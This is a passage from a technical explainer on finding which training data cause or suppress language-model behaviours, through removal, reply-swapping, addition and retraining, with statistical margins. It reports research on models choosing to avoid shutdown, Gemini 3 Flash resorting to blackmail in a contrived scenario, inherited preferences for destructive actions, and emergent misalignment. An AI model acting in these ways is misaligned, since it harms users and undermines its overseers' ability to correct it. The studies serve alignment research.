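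Training on reversed text and training with hidden names both make the model predict the name from the description. The model probably lacked that practice, which either the data or the objective can supply. The practice does not seem to teach a general rule, since Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse remained far apart in the models' activations, as if stored separately. These objectives can also leave other gaps. Allen-Zhu and Li found that BERT-style models, which learn by restoring hidden words, could not answer questions about the biographies they were trained on unless the answer was a single word or a set of independent words.

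### Additions and removals that changed a behaviour

When a model lacks a habit, comparing it with a model that has the habit can suggest what to add to its training data. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play an arithmetic game. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already tended to check its work and to backtrack when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so the habits mattered more than the solutions. But Qwen's developers have not published its pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check whether Qwen acquired the habits from similar text.

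*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether stories and articles about AI influence how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI. The experiment used four 6.9-billion-parameter models and 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Two of the models received extra synthetic text, about 1% of their training data, in which AI systems faced similar situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. No synthetic text was written for the second set of questions.

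| Pretraining data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% could reflect a weak preference for acceptable actions more than an attraction to bad ones. Removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate, so that text accounts for some of the misaligned choices. But adding good examples lowered the rate much further, and worked about equally well with or without the ordinary text. The error bars cover only differences between prompts, so chance variation in training could explain the smaller gaps in the table.

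These differences partly survived later training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples started worse than the unfiltered one but ended up better. An investigator should therefore measure the effect of added data on the finished model as well as on the base model. Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, so this kind of test doesn't always need a full pretraining run.

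An experiment that changes several things at once is harder to interpret. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added moral lessons in the style of web pages and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. They also filtered and rewrote harmful text and tagged what remained. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this overall result does not show how much of the fall came from the added refusals.

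Removing text tests the link between data and behaviour from the other side. In work at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without, on the same number of examples. On a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they report the drop relative to the score above chance:

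(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The filter therefore removed text that the model had used, but two-thirds of the above-chance score remained. The remaining score could come from harmful text that the filter missed, from ordinary science, or from skill at guessing between options. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed that skill at guessing matters.

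Searching for the right text can introduce errors. In a test on synthetic documents, Chen and colleagues got their best results from a large model prompted to recognise harmful text. When they added this classifier as a second step in filtering the real corpus, the trained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that the synthetic documents were too unlike the real ones. A classifier used to show that a kind of text is absent could fail for the same reason, so it is worth testing it on real documents first.

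### Why a remedy does not prove the cause

If adding text to the training data restores a missing behaviour, this shows that the addition works for that model, in that amount and at that stage of training. The behaviour may still have been missing partly or even mainly for another reason, just as a lamp can light a room that is dark because the curtains are closed.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer questions after pretraining on either restated biographies or sample questions. The lack of restated biographies and the lack of sample questions therefore explain the original failure equally well, and choosing between them depends on what someone expected the data to contain. For the reversal curse, changing the training objective works without any new text, so even the claim that the data lacked something assumes a fixed objective.

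The amount of text needed to restore the behaviour can help narrow down the explanations. Suppose a model that has the behaviour was trained on 1,000 documents of a kind that the failing model never saw. If adding about 1,000 of them to the failing model's training restores the behaviour, their absence plausibly explains the difference between the models. If it takes 100,000, the first model probably acquired the behaviour in some other way, and the added documents are compensating for the lack of it. If ten are enough, the failing model probably had most of the ability already, and the added documents only brought it out.

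When adding text fails to produce the behaviour, missing text may still be the cause. The added text may have come too late, as fine-tuning did for the single biographies, or it may have had the wrong form. Berglund and colleagues' 30 paraphrases of each fact did not improve answers to reversed questions, because every paraphrase kept the original order. GPT-3 scored 96.7% on facts it had seen in the order of the question, but an investigator who stopped after the paraphrases failed might have concluded that more text could not help.

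## Testing the answer by retraining

Suppose an investigator suspects that 3,000 preference pairs have made a model refuse less often. An influence estimate or a search of the data may have pointed to those pairs, but the investigator has to remove them and retrain the model to see whether the refusals return.

### What to compare the new model with

Suppose the original model refuses 40% of a set of harmful requests, and the model trained without the suspected pairs refuses 55%. Some of the 15-point gain may come from less preference training, regardless of which pairs were left out. To check this, the investigator trains another model without 3,000 randomly chosen pairs. If that model refuses 50% of the requests, the choice of pairs explains only 5 of the 15 points.

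The random examples should resemble the suspected ones in length and similar respects, because removing long documents removes more training text than removing short ones. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained small models on Wikipedia and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, for example "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each of 15 points of grammar, they used influence estimates to pick 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the training text, that seemed to support the right choice without containing the construction being tested. They retrained the models without these sentences, and again without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

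Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 points of grammar, by an extra 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues had selected the sentences with one set of test items and measured the damage with another, so the result does not depend on particular items. The damage was also specific. Removing the sentences selected for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, and on the others by 0.3. These models had only about 67 million parameters, but the same checks apply to a large one. For example, if refusals return but the maths score collapses, the investigator may have undone the whole training stage.

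When removal has no effect, some of the relevant text may still be in the data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an attempt to remove facts from the training data in one of a model's two languages. Removing the sentences that contained both halves of a fact was not enough. When the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject, one accuracy score on the harder version of the test fell from 30.1% to 24.4%, close to the base model's 24.1%. A random-removal control showed that the amount of text removed did not explain the drop.

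The investigator can also add the suspected examples to other training data that leave the behaviour intact, since returning them to the original set would only recreate the original model. If the behaviour then disappears, the examples are enough to suppress it in that setting. When several causes are each enough to suppress the behaviour, this test can succeed where removal fails, because any one of them still has an effect when added to data without the others.

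### How large a difference has to be

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each shows the behaviour about half the time. Their scores will differ somewhat by chance even if their true rates are the same. The usual 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.139

or about 14 points, and an investigator cannot tell a smaller difference from chance. The margin shrinks to about 8 points if both rates are near 10%, and to about 7 points if each model answers 400 questions at rates near 50%. These margins still leave a good chance of missing a real effect. With 100 questions, a true difference of 14 points would fall below the margin in about half of all experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the difference would have to be about 20 points.

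This calculation covers only the randomness in the answers. Training adds its own randomness, which depends on the seed, the number that sets random elements such as the order of the examples. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained models on another model's transcripts to see whether they picked up its preference for destructive actions. After one of the 1,200 transcripts was removed, the rate for one seed rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, while the average over three seeds rose only from 35.5% to 41.8%. Someone who had trained only with that seed might have credited the transcript with a 19-point effect.

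Asking more questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. If the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for comparing two single runs with 100 questions each is about 20 points. Asking each model 10,000 questions reduces it only to about 14. Training five models on each side, with 100 questions each, reduces it to about 9, or slightly more if the investigator has to estimate the variation from those same runs.

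Pairing the runs helps too. Dai and colleagues trained five pairs of models for each point of grammar, and both models in a pair started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. If the choice of sentences made no difference, either model in a pair would be equally likely to do worse. The chance that the expected one would do worse in all five pairs is

1 / 2⁵ = 1/32

or about 3%. With four pairs it would be about 6%, so an investigator who relies on this test needs at least five pairs to meet the usual 5% threshold.

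### Filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tested whether filtering could remove seven habits that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 shows more often after fine-tuning. The habits are using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user.

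Repeating the full fine-tuning many times would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee ran a smaller version. They started from the mid-trained checkpoint and used a 1% sample of the data, about 25,000 examples. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only an adapter, a much smaller set of added parameters.

Rosser and Lee ranked the examples for each habit in four ways. A language-model judge scored each example. A probe, trained to separate replies that strongly showed the habit from replies that strongly lacked it, scored each example's activations. A method based on Xiao and Aranguri's compared how fine-tuning had changed the activations on each example with how it had changed them on prompts that bring out the habit. The fourth ranking used EK-FAC's influence estimates. Rosser and Lee then removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples, retrained the adapter and tested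 the model with 100 questions per habit.

For most habits, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing the same number at random. Removing the top 2,500 did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) used "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The habit of presenting both sides gradually declined as Rosser and Lee removed more examples in the judge's order, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random.

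Removing the examples that the probe had ranked highest for ethical frameworks reduced that habit, but the result was misleading. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit, apparently because the retraining had failed to turn it into an assistant.

To check that the rankings could work, Rosser and Lee created a test case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They removed half of the 12,000 examples according to each ranking, retrained the model, and counted misaligned replies among 800 answers.

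| Examples removed | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random half | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Top half by activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Top half by probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Top half by language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| All the risky examples, identified by source | 100% | 0.00% |

Random removal cut misaligned replies by almost five points, although it left the proportions of risky and ordinary examples nearly unchanged. EK-FAC cut them by 1.8 points more than that, which could easily be chance, since the margin of error for 800 answers is about 3.5 points even before allowing for differences between training runs. The judge and the probe clearly worked, but the cause was relatively easy to find because half the examples had the same obvious fault. Success on planted data doesn't show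 that a method would find a cause spread thinly through ordinary data.

Another experiment suggests why filtering failed for most of the real habits. Rosser and Lee trained the adapter on coding problems alone, and separately on science and reasoning problems alone. Most of the habits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides, which coding exercises are unlikely to teach. Rosser and Lee suggest that the mid-trained model had already learned these habits as part of how assistants behave, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Fine-tuning may instead teach the habits through small effects spread over all the data.

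Two further tests support the first explanation for some habits. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay" made it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some habits closed the gap entirely. Rosser and Lee also repeated the fine-tuning on a checkpoint from before mid-training, and filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid.

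### Refusal, the exception

Refusal was the only habit that Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce by removing high-ranked examples. It did not increase when they trained the adapter only on coding problems or started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay". The model refused again when they trained on the coding problems plus the examples that the judge and the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, and it refused more than the model trained on the sample without its top 10%.

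In this experiment, the missing behaviour is compliance. Suppose a developer expects a model to help with a crude but legal joke, as the earlier checkpoint did, but the fine-tuned model refuses. If removing refusal examples makes the model comply again, those examples are, by definition, suppressing examples. The experiment therefore traces the suppression to examples that a developer can remove, and the add-back test supports the same conclusion. In the OLMo 2 case, the missing behaviour was refusal, and Xiao and Aranguri restored much of it by removing pairs that favoured compliance.

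The scores measured how much the model refused and redirected, so a lower score does not guarantee a helpful answer. The model could also have become evasive or incoherent. This is a real possibility because only 49% of the small fine-tuned model's replies were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3.

The small scale limits the other results as well. Training an adapter on 1% of the data may bring out what the model already knows more than teach it anything new, and filtering could work differently in the full fine-tuning stage. A single comparison on a yes-or-no test with 100 questions could also miss an effect of 14 points or more. Rosser and Lee scored most habits from −5 to 5, so their margin would differ, but their results are better evidence against large effects of filtering than against small ones.

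Their most surprising result, which may also be the least secure, is that the model used bold as often as before after they deleted the symbols that mark bold text from the training data. A commenter who attempted a quick replication with Claude reported that deleting the symbols helped when applied to the right data, and understood the original experiment to have changed only the coding data. The commenter also found that the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, against 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions were different, and warned that the replication could itself contain subtle mistakes.

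### Replacing the answers instead of removing them

Dropping an example removes whatever it taught, but it doesn't teach the model what to do instead. In June 2026, the Google DeepMind team that had compared Gemini's training stages tested whether replacing the replies in the examples works better. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, expresses negative emotion when users keep telling it that it is wrong, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives it the chance.

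The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash twice on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. One run used the replies Olmo was trained on, which other open models had written, and the other used replies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted only with Gemini's replies, so the replies must have made the difference. Negative emotion hardly depended on which model had written the replies, but it fell when the team used Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's own, so it may come from Gemini's usual prompts or from replies that occur only with them.

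The team then looked for the replies responsible. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts for which either set of replies mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 prompts for which either set included role-play. They trained models with these combinations:

| Replies to the selected prompts | Replies to the other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Disappears |
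| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Hardly changes |

Changing the replies to 5–7% of the prompts was therefore enough to add or remove each trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. A researcher who later repeated the blackmail experiment with open models found the same pattern. A model trained on another model's replies blackmailed in about 26% of trials. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while having a third model answer them instead cut it to 8.7%.

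Replacing replies keeps the prompts and the number of examples the same, which avoids one problem of removal, but it still needs a random comparison. When the Google DeepMind team swapped replies on randomly chosen prompts, date confusion rose steadily with the share of Gemini's replies. Only selecting for date mentions had a larger effect than that trend predicted. Almost every selection affected blackmail, including a selection of just 89 prompts in which a model had refused something. Role-play is therefore one source of the blackmail, but probably not the only one.

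The team had begun with seven explanations for why filtering fails. The results for date confusion and blackmail bear on them as follows.

| Possible explanation | Effect of the results |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter and are enough to teach it. | Still possible |
| The model picks up the trait from unrelated text written by a model with the same initial parameters (subliminal learning). | Weaker, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different initial parameters |
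| Fine-tuning teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it takes on traits that pretraining associated with Gemini. | Weaker in its simplest form, because the three traits responded differently |
| The remaining replies still fit a type of assistant that has the trait, so the model adopts the whole type. | Still possible, with mild support from the random swaps |
| The prompts do not cover the relevant situations, so the model falls back on pretraining. | Weaker, because changing only the replies changed the trait |
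| The choice of prompts produces the trait, however good the replies are. | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data can remove it. | Contradicted by the run with Olmo's replies |

In both remaining explanations, the cause extends beyond the examples a filter would pick. When the team drops the replies about dates, the model still learns something close to date confusion from Gemini's other replies. Replacing the date replies with Olmo's gives the model direct practice in reading a date without doubting it.

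### From present traits to missing ones

Date confusion, negative emotion and blackmail are behaviours that are present rather than missing. The swap experiments apply most directly to a missing behaviour when another behaviour has replaced it. For example, a model that doubts the date fails to accept it, and swapping in Olmo's replies restored that acceptance. For a missing refusal, the investigator would select the prompts with harmful requests and replace the replies with those of a model that refuses.

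A successful swap, like Luo and colleagues' rewritten replies, is ambiguous because it both removes the old examples and adds new ones that demonstrate the missing behaviour. To separate the two changes, the investigator can drop the old examples in one run and keep them but add the new ones in another. If dropping the old examples restores the behaviour, they were suppressing it. If the new examples work only without the old ones, the old ones were probably counteracting them.

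Retraining without certain prompts is also harder to interpret when it fails to restore a missing behaviour than when it fails to remove a present one. If the model still shows a trait after retraining, something else in training must be supporting it. A behaviour that is still missing may be suppressed by other data, or the model may never have learned it, in which case removing data could not restore it.

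The researcher who repeated the blackmail experiment also studied a behaviour that training had removed. Before training, a small Llama model denied about 1% of a set of documented facts that the Chinese government censors. After training on replies by Qwen, a Chinese model, to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, it denied more than 30%. Only four of the 20,000 examples concerned sensitive Chinese subjects, and removing them did not reduce the denials. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest replies reduced the rate to about 5%. Since the model had rarely denied these facts before training, the added replies counteracted the rest of the data, as Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems did.

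### When single examples stop mattering

Removal can also fail because the training set is so large that no single example makes a noticeable difference. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), which reports on a paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, calls this attribution decay. Dai and Gifford found that the larger an image-generating model's training set was, the less any one training image affected any one generated image. In large sets, they could often remove every picture by a given artist without changing the output.

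Measuring this by ordinary retraining would take one training run per image. Dai and Gifford instead built a generator from many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every component that had seen it, which gives an exact result without retraining. For each generated picture, they did this for every piece of training data in turn and recorded the largest change. They call this the counterfactual radius:

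radius = largest distance between the original output and any output with one piece of data removed

They trained 24 of these generators on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images. The radius shrank as the sets grew, following an inverse power law. If the radius fell with the square root of the number of images, a set 100 times as large would have a radius one-tenth the size. MIT reports the same decay in 1,282 models that Dai and Gifford trained separately at a small scale, so the result did not depend on the special design. The decay also persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data from sets of every size.

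Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged, and that if this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This conclusion applies only to pieces taken one at a time, because an overdetermined output can still depend on a group of examples. Attribution decay is therefore another reason to test examples in groups.

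Nobody has shown whether the same decay occurs in language models. The counterfactual radius also concerns a single output, whereas an investigator usually wants to explain a rate over many prompts. A well-chosen group of training examples can still have a large effect on that rate. The selected sentences in Dai, Zhou and colleagues' grammar experiments were 2.5% of the text, and the pairs whose removal restored many of OLMo 2's refusals were about 8% of the preference data.

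### What each result allows one to say

The table applies only if the investigator has compared every change with a random change of the same size, over several seeds, and has checked that the model kept its other abilities. "Removal" means leaving examples out, "swapping" means replacing the replies to existing prompts, and "addition" means adding new examples while keeping the old ones.

| Result | What one can say | What remains open |
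|---|---|---|
| Removal restores the behaviour | As a group, these examples suppressed the behaviour in this training set. | Which of them mattered, and whether other data also suppress it |
| Only swapping restores it | The replies to these prompts can control the behaviour, and the old replies probably counteract new ones that demonstrate it. | Whether the old replies caused the original loss, since removing them was not enough |
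| Only addition restores it | The new examples are enough to produce the behaviour in this model, in this amount and at this stage. | Whether the original data lacked something the model needed, or the new examples outweigh suppression by other data |
| Nothing restores it | None of these changes had an effect larger than the margin of error. | Whether the cause is an earlier stage, the training objective, data spread too widely to isolate, or examples that nobody tested |
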